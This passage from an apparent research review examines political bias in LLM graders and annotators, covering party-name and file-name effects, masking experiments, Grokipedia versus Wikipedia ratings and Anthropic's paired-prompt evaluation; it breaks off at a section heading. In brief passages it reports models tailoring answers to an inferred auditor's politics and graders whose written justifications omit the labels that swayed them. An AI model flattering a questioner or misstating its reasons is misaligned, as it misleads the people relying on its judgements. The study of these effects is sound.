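The normal curve peaks at about 0.40, so these shifts can change a probability by at most 0.22 × 0.40 and 0.16 × 0.40, or about 9 and 6 percentage points. A second version of the model in the appendix gives 9 and 8 points.

| Change in labels | People, at most | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| More "positive" under the Greens' name | 9 points | 13.9 points |
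| More "negative" under the Freedom Party's name | 6 to 8 points | 17.2 points |

The claim of amplification still holds, but the models' effect was probably about one and a half to three times the human effect, rather than the four times that the Freedom Party's coefficients suggest at first glance. Given the sampling error in both studies, the difference between models and humans could be due to chance for the Greens, but chance is a less likely explanation for the Freedom Party.

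The party name explains only part of some of the more striking gaps between models and people. Vallejo Vera and Driggers report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were 26.8 and 24.9 points more likely than people to give a negative label to statements attributed to the Freedom Party. The OpenAI models were also more negative than people when no party was named.

The models followed the names more rigidly than people did. When a statement seemed negative even without a name, the models called it negative almost 100% of the time under the Freedom Party's name, compared with about 80% for people. Under the Social Democrats' name, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative, while people's labels changed in both directions about equally often. Some of the change in people's labels is just disagreement between coders, since no coder rated a statement under two names. Getting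 the same scores after rerunning a model like GPT-4o therefore doesn't show whether a party's name influenced them.

### When a party cue is useful evidence

A party's name can reasonably help a model interpret a vague statement, such as the earlier one about immigrants crossing the border. Vallejo Vera and Driggers accept that using the name can make labels more valid if the model's beliefs about the party are correct. In the replication, statements that models had called neutral without a name were the most likely to change label when a name appeared, which fits the idea that models use the name to interpret unclear statements.

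Some of the changes are harder to defend. The OpenAI models were more likely than people to change a positive label to neutral when the statement carried the Freedom Party's name. The text had been clear enough for a positive label without the name, so the name overrode the text. The instructions asked only what stance the statement conveyed, not whether it was sincere, though a friendly sentence from a hostile party may deserve some suspicion.

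The purpose of the ratings also matters. Suppose a political scientist wants to know whether the Freedom Party has become more moderate since the 1990s. Annotators who see the party's name and assume it is still hostile will rate its newer, milder statements too negatively. That assumption may be right for most statements and still hide the change the researcher is looking for.

When raters say how much they agree with a statement, the source gives them less information. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Hanel and colleagues in which both Democrats and Republicans agreed more with politically uncontroversial aphorisms when the researchers attributed them to a politician from the rater's own party. An aphorism means much the same whoever repeats it, so favouritism is a more likely explanation than inference.

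Ratings of bias severity are closer to the aphorisms than to the manifesto statements. If two chatbots give identical answers about a wealth tax, the answers are equally slanted. A grader that scores one higher because of the company's name has made an error, unless the rubric is meant to measure the slant readers are likely to perceive, since the name may influence them too.

### Hiding the party from 4,000 people

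Van der Velden and colleagues tested whether masking, or removing names and labels that reveal a text's side, would make annotation depend less on the annotator. They surveyed about 2,000 people in the Netherlands in May 2022 and another 2,000 in the United States in January 2023. They preregistered the Dutch experiment, recording their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, but not the American one, which copied its design.

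Respondents read statements on four issues and said whether the speaker was in favour, against or took no stance. The researchers randomly varied whether the speaker was a real party or "X", and whether the sentence stated a position or left it open. They call the open sentences "underspecified". In one American example, Democrats or X wanted a wealth tax for the richest Americans. In the underspecified version, they wanted the tax system to work differently.

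The experiment compares statements labeled with a fitting party's name to statements with no party name. No respondent saw a statement under a rival party's name, so the experiment can't show how people would have reacted if, for example, it had attributed the demand for a wealth tax to Republicans.

The researchers found almost no overall effect of ideological distance, though they had expected people to misread parties far from their own position, especially when the sentence was vague. The Dutch coefficient was 0.002 per point on an 11-point scale, or 2 percentage points between the two ends. For vague sentences, the effects were small, and their direction varied with the country and the definition of a correct answer. The paper's results section and conclusion are also inconsistent about which country supported the hypothesis, so this result deserves little weight.

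Another hypothesis was that people who know more about politics would read more into vague sentences. The tests did not support this overall, though results again varied by country and by the definition of what counted as a correct answer. Under the strict, preregistered definition, "no stance" was the only correct answer to a vague sentence. The researchers later added a lenient definition that accepted a stance for most of the vague sentences, because readers routinely infer positions from context.

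Masking did not reduce the effect of ideological distance in either country, but this is a weak test of masking because there was hardly any effect to reduce. Masking did seem to reduce the influence of political knowledge, but only among the Dutch respondents and only under the lenient definition.

An exploratory analysis was more favourable to masking. People were 45 points less likely to read a vague sentence correctly than a clear one when the party's name was visible, and 30 points less likely when it was masked. But masking only cut the share of people who read a stance into a vague sentence from 85% to 80%, so most apparently did not need the party's name to infer one. The wording may have been enough, since someone who wants the tax system to work differently is presumably unhappy with it.

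The Dutch and American results therefore give no reason to think that raters' own politics strongly distort how they read clear policy statements. This doesn't contradict the toxicity studies, because judging whether a party favours a tax is a narrower task than judging whether a post is offensive, and leaves less room for the rater's values.

### National labels and the Taiwan example

Experiments with newer models have mostly attributed statements to sources other than political parties. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and one from Mistral. All four then rated how far they agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for 192,000 ratings in total. One condition gave no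 source. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the United States, or to an AI model.

When statements had no stated source, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of writer and rater. When they were attributed to "a person from China", agreement fell for all four models. The drop was largest on international relations, where it ranged from 24.4 points for DeepSeek to 2.6 for o3-mini. Grok's agreement fell by 14.2 points and Mistral's by 4.5, though Mistral's drop was not statistically significant.

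In one example, DeepSeek gave 85% to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the Chinese government's position that Taiwan is part of China.

Germani and Spitale call the pattern anti-Chinese bias. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* interprets it more narrowly, as models rating a statement lower when it doesn't fit what they expect its source to believe. The results on the war in Gaza favour this interpretation over a general bias against Chinese authors. DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements about the war when they were attributed to a Chinese author, and slightly less when they were attributed to an American.

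A poor fit on Taiwan and Ukraine can't be the whole explanation, however. DeepSeek's agreement fell by an average of 6.2 points across all 24 topics, and only three of those were about international relations. Even a 24-point drop on those three accounts for at most half of the average drop. The models may also have registered a poor fit on other topics, such as human rights. A better test would attribute statements that defend the Chinese government to Chinese and non-Chinese authors. If fit explains the drop, the Chinese label should raise agreement with these statements.

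Either way, the label caused an error if the task was to judge the argument, because a case for Taiwanese independence doesn't become weaker when a Chinese person makes it.

DeepSeek mentioned the author's nationality in its explanation, but graders often leave such labels out. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), LLM graders compared pairs of answers that carried invented labels. They consistently preferred answers labeled as written in 2025 to those labeled as written in 1950, and generally preferred answers attributed to people to those attributed to an LLM. None of their written justifications cited the label as a reason. Reading a grader's explanations is therefore a poor way to check whether a label influenced it.

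### File names and 2026 models

The most recent evidence comes from *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026). Popov, an economist, asked three current models to score the writing quality of four of his own unpublished texts from 0 to 10. He varied only the file name, which was either neutral or ended in "from Sergey", "from Chen", "from ChatGPT", "from Claude" or "from Gemini". Each model scored each text under each file name 152 times, for a total of 10,944 scores.

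| Grader | AI name compared with "Sergey" or a neutral name, average | Largest difference between two names on one text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | 0.68 |

The average effects are small, 1% or 2% of the scale. The effects on single texts are larger and don't always have the same direction. Gemini scored "Chen" 0.24 points above "Sergey" on one text and 0.35 points below on another, while its average difference was 0.05. All scores fell between 2.5 and 6.8, so a difference of 0.85 covers a fifth of the range the models used.

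Four texts is a small sample, so Popov ran a second experiment on 90 texts written by LLMs. All three graders scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when they were attributed to AI names rather than human names. The effect of the labels still depended on the text. More than 80% of the variation due to labels was specific to the text for Claude, compared with a little over a third for the other two models.

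The texts were about subjects such as chess, economics and travel, and the file names didn't mention a party, so these effects may not be the same size in political grading. But opposite effects could also cancel out in tests that use party names. If a Republican label lowered scores for texts on immigration and raised them equally for texts on taxes, the average effect would be zero, and an audit that reported only the average would miss both effects.

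The label's effect may also depend on how the grader receives it. Popov had to include the file name in the prompt. When he uploaded real files instead, in a small check with one model and one text, the label's effect changed. Results from plain-text prompts may therefore not apply to products that open attachments.

### Masking as a remedy

Popov suggests scrambling file names and other metadata before grading. This is easy to do, and it removes the cue instead of telling the grader to ignore it. Scores may still be biased if other details in the text reveal the source.

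Abboud and colleagues ran the most thorough test of masking on an LLM grader. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the main grader in *Poli-Bias*, their test with swapped country names. They hid the names in 1,050 pairs of answers and had Claude grade the pairs again.

Masking hardly changed the scores. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between numerical scores that is 1 when they are identical, was 0.97 between masked and unmasked grading. It was 0.99 between Claude's first and second gradings of unmasked pairs. The ranking of the seven tested models stayed the same with masking.

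Masking lowered the scores for countries in conflict or tension by 0.20 points more than those for fictional countries. Without masking, the seven models scored on average about 1.1 points worse on countries in conflict or tension than on the controls, so the grader's reaction to the names might account for about a sixth of that difference. The share could be larger for Google's Gemma 4, whose difference was only 0.50 points.

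The effect may be so much smaller than in the Austrian replication because the tasks differ. The Austrian statements were single sentences without context, and the party name was often the best clue to their meaning. Claude saw two long answers side by side, was told that their facts were identical, and was instructed to give a score of 2 or 3 only for differences it could support with quotations. Claude Opus 4.5 is also much newer than GPT-4o, and the experiments don't separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

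Claude's scores might also have stayed the same because it was biased but could still tell which countries the masked answers were about. For example, an analysis of a conflict between China and Taiwan might give them away by discussing whether one side is a state at all. A direct check would be to ask Claude to guess the hidden names and see how often it is right.

Stable scores can also be incorrect. Abboud and colleagues used a second grader, GLM-4.7, which was much stricter than Claude on countries in conflict or tension, giving scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher out of 15. The two graders still ranked the tested models almost identically for even-handedness.

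The two human annotators graded without seeing the models' scores. On the randomly chosen half of their 50 pairs, Claude's agreement with them was 0.69 on weighted kappa, compared with 0.81 between the two annotators. On all 50 pairs, which included cases chosen for strong disagreement, the figures were 0.50 and 0.75.

*C-QUERI* (2025) tested how well a speaker's party can be predicted from questions asked in US congressional hearings. Accuracy reached 92% when speakers' names stayed in the text, but a small language model scored below 60% with the names removed. Masking therefore works fairly well on short questions, provided it covers people's names as well as party labels.

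The source of a longer text is harder to hide. In *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026), a classifier identified speakers' parties with 88.6% accuracy after combining its predictions across all of a speaker's longer speeches. A grader that reads a few paragraphs has much less text to work from, but the style of a chatbot's answer can also reveal its source. In Popov's second experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored texts from their own model families higher even when the file name was neutral.

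The prompt can also reveal who is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models' answers to opinion questions shifted considerably when the person asking claimed to work for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The models were answering questions rather than grading texts, but an evaluator who masks the texts should probably also keep the names of partisan organisations out of the grading prompt.

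Masking can't hide that an answer argues for a wealth tax, because that is its content. A grader that checks accuracy also needs to know which party a claim is about, since "Party A raised taxes in 2021" can't be verified. An evaluator can therefore hide the names while the grader scores wording and balance, then show them when it checks facts. Grading a sample with and without the names, as Abboud and colleagues did, would also show how much they affect the scores, as long as the grader can't guess the hidden names.

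## Which way LLM graders lean

Changing the name attached to a text shows whether the name affects the score. Researchers test which way graders lean on the content itself by giving several LLM graders the same political texts and comparing the results.

If a panel of graders finds more bias in right-wing articles than in left-wing ones, the graders may have a political tilt, the right-wing articles may really be more biased, or both. Some studies instead count how often grades differ from reference labels, such as expert ratings of news outlets. Those differences could reflect a tilt in the graders, the labels, or both.

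### Four graders on Grokipedia and Wikipedia

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by its model Grok, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four LLMs rate both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians from 145 countries, all of whom had served in government. The graders were Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5.

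Each grader read one article at a time and rated it on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" the politician (−2) through neutral (0) to "strongly biased in favor" (+2). The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia's policy does, for example by requiring a text to present all significant viewpoints in proportion and avoid taking sides. In the table, severity is the average distance from neutral in either direction.

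| Grader | Neutral, Grokipedia | Neutral, Wikipedia | Severity, Grokipedia | Severity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 15.2% | 34.7% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Grok | 65.6% | 70.0% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Mistral | 79.2% | 86.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek | 84.1% | 89.7% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

All four graders, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. But the graders differed far more than the encyclopedias did. Across both encyclopedias, DeepSeek called 86.9% of articles neutral and Claude only 25%. If Claude had graded only Wikipedia and DeepSeek only Grokipedia, Wikipedia would have looked more than three times as biased as Grokipedia.

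The four graders gave identical ratings to 23.96% of the articles and ratings within one point of each other to 88.24%. Both figures depend heavily on how often each grader chose "neutral". Claude chose it for only a quarter of the articles, so all four could have agreed on "neutral" for at most a quarter. The other three chose it most of the time, and "neutral" is within one point of both "somewhat biased against" and "somewhat biased in favor". The 88.24% therefore shows that the graders rarely contradicted each other about the direction of bias, but not that they usually agreed on one.

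To test whether the ratings depended on politics, Vlahos and colleagues took experts' scores for each politician's party on nine dimensions and estimated how the ratings changed with each dimension, holding the others constant. The strongest result was for economic policy. For each standard deviation further right a party was, ratings of Grokipedia's articles were 0.221 points more favourable, while ratings of Wikipedia's hardly changed (−0.005). Support for LGBT equality was associated with less favourable ratings in Grokipedia (−0.095) and more favourable ones in Wikipedia (+0.077).

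A political tilt in the graders that affects both encyclopedias equally can't explain these gaps. Suppose the graders lean left and read every description of a right-wing politician as more favourable than it is, by 0.1 points per standard deviation. The correct figures would then be about +0.12 for Grokipedia and −0.11 for Wikipedia, but the difference would still be about 0.23. So the texts probably differ in how they treat the economic right. It is much less certain which encyclopedia is closer to neutral, because Wikipedia's score near zero is only right if the graders have no tilt.

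Vlahos and colleagues argue that the patterns can't be an artifact of rater bias, since Grok found more bias in its own text. This is good evidence against self-preference as the cause, but all four graders could still share a tilt, and no human raters checked their scores. The regressions give each grader its own baseline but assume a politician's ideology affects every grader's ratings equally, so they can't show whether, for example, Claude tilts more than Grok. Because the prompt named the politician, the name itself may have influenced the ratings, as party names did in the Austrian experiment.

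### The control texts in PoliticsBench

Khetan and Khetan reported close agreement among three graders: Grok 4.1, the furthest right in their early tests; GPT-4.1 mini, the furthest left; and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in between. But the panel may have had no clearly right-wing member. Grok's own answers on the benchmark averaged −7.8, slightly right of centre but not significantly different from zero, while the other seven models tested were all clearly on the left.

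Khetan and Khetan conclude from their control texts that the graders "strongly penalize right responses". The balanced text scored +15.5, the left-leaning text +50.1 and the right-leaning text −62.3, which puts the right-leaning text 77.8 points from the balanced one and the left-leaning text 34.6 points from it.

The right-leaning text may have been more extreme. The paper doesn't print the control texts or report any independent judgement of how extreme they were. With only one text on each side, a few strong phrases could account for the difference.

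The rubric could also produce this pattern even if the graders had no political lean. They scored each text on ten traits from 0 to 20 rather than placing it directly on a left–right scale. The benchmark converts each score to a range from −10 to +10, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. "Nuanced pragmatism" counts as left-wing, with a weight of +0.875, and "moral certainty" counts as right-wing, with a weight of −1.

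A balanced text will naturally score high on nuance and low on certainty. Suppose it gets 18 and 4, which convert to +8 and −6:

8 × 0.875 + (−6) × (−1) = 13

These two traits alone would put the text 13 points to the left, close to the +15.5 the graders gave. A forceful text on either side would get roughly the opposite scores, which would move it to the right. If two equally extreme texts would otherwise have scored +56.2 and −56.2, a shift of 6.1 points to the right would give the published +50.1 and −62.3.

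The trait scores in this example are invented, but in the actual benchmark the same two traits account for about a third of the gap between Claude's and Grok's overall scores, because the graders rated Claude's answers as more nuanced and Grok's as more certain. A better control would use several pairs of mirrored texts that people from both parties had judged equally extreme, and would also calculate the scores without these two traits.

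### News articles and outlet labels

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 models' ratings of news articles with reference labels from Ground News, a news aggregator that averages the ratings of three media-monitoring organisations. The models read the headline and opening paragraph of about 1,000 articles from late 2025 and scored each article from −3 (far left) to +3 (far right).

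On average, the models placed articles 0.26 points to the left of the reference label, and 24 of the 26 models erred in that direction. The shift was 0.45 points for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.33 for GPT-5 and 0.07 for GPT-4o.

Sakhawat and colleagues describe this as a tendency to label neutral articles as left-leaning, but the average shift covers all the articles, not just the neutral ones, and some of it could come from caution. The reference labels averaged 0.09 points to the right of centre, so a grader that called every article "center" would show a leftward shift of 0.09 points, a third of the observed shift.

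The models also matched the reference labels less often for right-wing outlets. The table's article counts are approximate because the paper reports the combined number of labels from all 26 models.

| Reference label | Articles | Models' accuracy | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 3 | 19.2% | 1.31 |
| Left | 55 | 42.4% | 1.01 |
| Lean left | 311 | 31.4% | 0.88 |
| Center | 353 | 47.6% | 0.69 |
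| Lean right | 175 | 19.9% | 1.11 |
| Right | 130 | 25.5% | 1.61 |
| Far right | 28 | 2.1% | 1.88 |

The paper highlights that the models recognised far-left content about nine times as often as far-right content, but that ratio means little because only three articles were far-left. The models also recognised "left" content more often than "right" content, and that comparison is based on more articles.

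These results could come from a left-wing tilt in the models or from the way Ground News assigns labels. Ground News rates outlets, and every article gets its outlet's label. If a far-right site reports an earthquake in plain language, "center" is the best answer, but the study counts it as an error of three points. The models would appear to lean left if the right-wing outlets in the sample published more plain news than the left-wing ones, or put their slant in later paragraphs that the models did not see.

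The reference labels may also be biased. Sakhawat and colleagues note that the monitoring organisations often disagree, particularly about left-leaning outlets, and that one rates some publications closer to the centre than another does. If the average of their ratings places left-leaning outlets too close to the centre, a model that classifies those outlets' articles correctly will seem to lean left.

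The models' answers to a political questionnaire did not predict their errors. The correlation between economic position and error on economic news was only 0.065. But nearly all the models were economically left and socially libertarian, so there was little variation to test. The result is still a reason not to infer a grader's lean from its questionnaire answers.

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) avoided the problem with outlet labels by using 1,265 articles that experts at the media-rating organisation AllSides had individually labelled left, center or right. Extra training on such labels raised GPT-4o mini's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) against the experts' labels from 50 to 72 out of 100.

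Chatterjee then estimated whether an article's sentiment towards nine groups of topics affected its label. Sentiment had no significant effect on the experts' labels, but it had three significant effects on the trained model's labels, including a shift to the right for articles positive about Donald Trump's presidency. Such a model could match the experts on most articles and still misread a conservative's criticism of Trump.

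The evidence for this shortcut is modest. The study made 36 such comparisons across four sets of labels. Four were significant at the 5% level, when about two would be expected by chance. The effects were also small, at most about 2% of the distance between two labels for a one-point change in sentiment.

### Hate speech and biased wording

In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) compared groups of raters with each other rather than with reference labels, using about 136,000 labels from 8,000 annotators. They tested whether annotators with a given trait labelled posts about each targeted group differently from annotators without it. They then had Solar, a small open model, relabel every post in the role of the original annotator, with the same age, gender, ideology and other traits.

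People's labels differed significantly in 900 of the 1,950 combinations (46%), and the model's in 65 (3.3%). Both showed a difference in 36 combinations. Across these, the people's bias had almost no correlation (−0.1) with the model's, counting both direction and strength. Three other small models gave similar results.

Giorgi and colleagues compared the model in one role with the same model in other roles, so any tilt it had in every role would cancel out. Their result therefore doesn't show that the model was less tilted than people. It does suggest that telling a model to answer as a conservative is a poor substitute for asking conservatives, at least with small models from 2024.

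Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, studied the detection of biased wording in news sentences, a task closer to grading political bias. Three small LLMs labelled the sentences by majority vote, and the researchers compared a classifier trained on those labels with one trained on experts' labels.

The two classifiers performed almost equally well on a test set labelled by experts. Their labels had correlations of 0.66 and 0.68 with the experts' labels. The classifier trained on LLM labels was slightly stricter. It found 81% of the biased sentences, while the other found 77%, but 12.5% of the sentences it flagged were not biased, compared with 8.4% for the other classifier.

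The researchers also altered sentences to see whether the classifiers' labels changed. When they added loaded words such as "shockingly" to neutral sentences, the classifier trained on LLM labels detected the bias 66% of the time, compared with 41% for the other classifier. But when they replaced one minority with another, which should make no difference, the LLM-trained classifier changed its label in 15% of cases, compared with 10.5% for the other. Its labels therefore depended somewhat more on which group a sentence was about.

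None of this measures a left–right tilt. Horych and colleagues also balanced their training data so that exactly half the sentences from each part of the political spectrum were labelled as biased. This helps prevent a classifier from learning to associate one side with bias, but it also means the final dataset can't show whether the LLMs had flagged one side's sentences more often.

### Possible causes of a left tilt

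Some of the older evidence that models' scores can lean left comes from a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues. Reward models trained only to prefer true statements still gave higher scores to left-leaning political statements than to right-leaning ones. However, the left-leaning and right-leaning statements may not have been equally good. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote all 13,855 pairs, and on climate change, for instance, the left-leaning statement may often be closer to the scientific consensus.

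The results by topic suggest that accuracy does not fully explain the tilt. The models trained on truthfulness favoured left-leaning statements most strongly on labor unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. On climate change, their preference for the left did not differ significantly from the baseline. They favoured right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty. The size of the tilt an audit finds may therefore depend on which topics it includes.

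Fulay and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was political content in the training data, but this made up only about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others even before they removed it. The second was that the models might have learned from style, for example if words like "not" were more common in both false and right-leaning statements. A simple model that used only short word sequences reproduced the political pattern for just one of the four datasets.

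The tilt may come partly from what models learn before any training on truthfulness, just as Christian and colleagues traced broader values to the underlying language models. The tilt was also usually stronger in larger models.

Unlike a reward model, an LLM grader has a rubric, which might counteract a tilt if the grader applies it.

### Whether graders apply the definition they are given

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on five toxicity datasets that each define toxicity differently. Their plain-language summary, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example of "you are awful at this", which may be toxic in an online game but isn't hate speech because it doesn't target a protected group.

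The researchers asked each model to explain toxicity in its own words and measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition labelled that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets.

Better instructions helped only a little. The models first labelled each text knowing only the name of the task. Adding the definition, examples or both corrected 34.8% of their errors on average, and 20.8% of the errors where a model had reported more than 90% confidence.

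However, the models did respond to the definitions. When Casanova and colleagues supplied a definition from the wrong dataset, the share of texts that the models flagged changed in the expected direction. With narrow definitions of hate speech, the flagged share was 7 to 12 percentage points below the share in the reference labels, and with the broadest definition it was 13 points above. The models' average confidence hardly changed, so it could not be used to detect that the definition was wrong.

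Instructions therefore seem better at changing how strict a model is overall than at correcting its individual judgements. If the same is true of political grading, telling a grader to count only severe bias could lower all its scores without reducing the gap between the two sides. This would fit the Austrian experiment, in which telling models to ignore the party did not remove the party's effect.

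The reference labels may also be wrong, so a model that keeps its answer despite better instructions may be right. One of the mismatched definitions gave slightly higher accuracy than the correct ones (82.6% compared with 82.0%), which suggests that the annotators did not always follow their dataset's definition. The models were fairly old, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3, so current graders may follow definitions more closely.

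In a small test of this kind for the Grokipedia audit, Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition of neutrality from the prompt for 100 pairs of articles, and 86.25% of the ratings stayed the same. They take this as evidence that the definition did not favour Wikipedia. But the graders may have learned a similar idea of neutrality in training, possibly from Wikipedia itself, and applied it with or without the definition. Supplying a clearly different definition would be a better test. If the ratings still did not change, the graders would probably be using their own idea of neutrality.

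## How AI companies grade their models for political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic both published political bias scores for their own models in late 2025, after a US executive order gave them a new commercial reason to do so. President Donald Trump signed the order in July, barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*). The order names diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as threats to reliable AI.

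The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had until November 20 to tell agencies how to buy models that meet the order's standards of "truth seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It has since issued guidance, which Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* calls a reasonable start. But according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, the order's definition of bias leans towards the government's positions on contested issues. A model that argued equally well for and against diversity programmes would do well on a test of equal treatment but might not count as neutral under the order.

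### Anthropic's Paired Prompts

Anthropic had been checking its models for political bias by hand since February 2025. That November, it published an automated test that uses 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The pairs cover 150 topics in US politics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, assessments of evidence and funny stories. Each topic apparently appears once in each type of task, since 150 times nine is 1,350.

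The tested model answers both requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the answers. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the published code and documentation, the grader has three options:

- (A) the first answer is better
- (B) the second answer is better
- (C) the answers are similarly helpful

The rubric's criteria for a better response depend on the task. Graders judge arguments on evidence and persuasiveness, stories on originality, craft and engagement, and explanations on coverage, clarity and accuracy.

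A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. Anthropic grades each pair using the probability that Claude, the grader, assigns to "C", rather than recording its choice. A pair counts as even-handed if that probability is above 0.5. The tested model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

Suppose Claude assigns 0.45 to "C", 0.30 to "A" and 0.25 to "B". The pair fails, even though "similarly helpful" was the most likely verdict. The score measures how often a model treats the sides unequally, but not which side it favours, because a pair fails whether the left or the right got the better answer. A model that gives conservatives worse answers in 6% of pairs would score 94%, and so would a model that gives each side worse answers in 3%. Because the code is public, anyone who runs the test can count the "A" and "B" verdicts separately.

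For the other two measures, the grader scores one answer at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. The refusal scale runs from doing what the user asked to unhelpfully declining, and caveats or apologies don't count as refusing. The scale for opposing perspectives runs from a clear, confident argument to one so hedged that its position is hard to make out. For each scale, Anthropic adds the probabilities of a 4 and a 5, averages the result over the pair of answers and again applies a threshold of 0.5.

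The averages can hide one-sided behaviour. A model that hedges every conservative essay and no liberal one could get the same score for opposing perspectives as a model that hedges half of each. Anthropic treats a high score as a sign that the model considers counterarguments, but someone who asked for a persuasive essay may not want one that scores 4 or 5 for hedging.

These were the results for even-handedness. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

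| Model | Even-handed pairs | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | no |
| Grok 4 | 96% | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | no |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | yes |

Claude's system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed, and Anthropic has found that system prompts can noticeably affect the results. GPT-5 might have done better with one, although Gemini came first without one. On opposing perspectives, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest with 46%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 35%, Grok 4 with 34% and Llama 4 with 31%. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1 and 3% for Sonnet 4.5. Grok 4 almost never refused.

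Anthropic still used the same 1,350 pairs in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Most of the improvement came on requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to convince the user of a position. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Anthropic says "a Claude grader" produced the scores but doesn't name the version.

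At a score of 98.3%, only about 23 pairs failed, so this test can show little further improvement. Comparing the 2026 scores with those from 2025 is also risky, because Anthropic updates the evaluation from time to time and warns that these updates have changed earlier models' results.

### How well Anthropic's graders agreed

Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade part of the material, using 250 prompts for each tested model, to check whether the results depended on the grader. The table shows how often two graders agreed on whether a pair was even-handed.

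| Graders | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 92% | 0.55 |
| People, in a similar task | 85% | not reported |

Kappa is much lower than the percentages because most pairs are even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Anthropic acknowledges this imbalance and considers the comparison with people more informative than the absolute figures.

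That comparison is hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report who the human raters were, how many took part or what their politics were. If they included both Democrats and Republicans, some of their disagreement may have been political, and graders that never disagreed politically would not necessarily be better. If they all leaned the same way, their 85% agreement could overstate how well people agree. The task was also only "similar", so it may have been harder.

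A higher rate of agreement doesn't make the models more accurate than the human raters. Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude agreed with those raters, which would be more useful to know.

Anthropic also compared the overall scores that different graders gave to the tested models.

| Measure | Correlation, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 | Correlation, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even-handedness | above 0.99 | 0.86 |
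| Opposing perspectives | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Refusals | 0.91 | 0.82 |

Anthropic concludes that the results did not depend strongly on the grader. But there were only six tested models, and Llama 4's score for even-handedness was 23 points below the next lowest. Suppose a second grader also gave Llama 4 66% but dealt out the other five scores at random. The correlation with the published scores would still be 0.94 on average. So a correlation of 0.86 says very little about whether GPT-5 would put the leading models in the same order. (Rank correlations would be less sensitive to Llama 4's score, and Anthropic's documents use different symbols for the same figures.)

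The order of the top four models is especially uncertain. Only three points separate Gemini 2.5 Pro from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude and GPT-5 disagreed on 8% of verdicts as graders. If those disagreements affected some models more than others, a change of grader could reverse the order.

Scores for opposing perspectives depend even more on the grader. OpenAI does not provide GPT-5's probabilities, so Anthropic asked GPT-5 for a plain answer and looked for the threshold at which Claude's probabilities best matched GPT-5's answers. A threshold of 0.5 worked well enough for even-handedness and refusals, but Anthropic had to lower it to 0.1 for opposing perspectives. This implies that GPT-5 labeled many answers as heavily hedged when Claude had assigned that label a low probability. The published 46% for Claude Opus 4.1 would probably have been higher with GPT-5 as the main grader.

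### Llama 4 and two readings of one rubric

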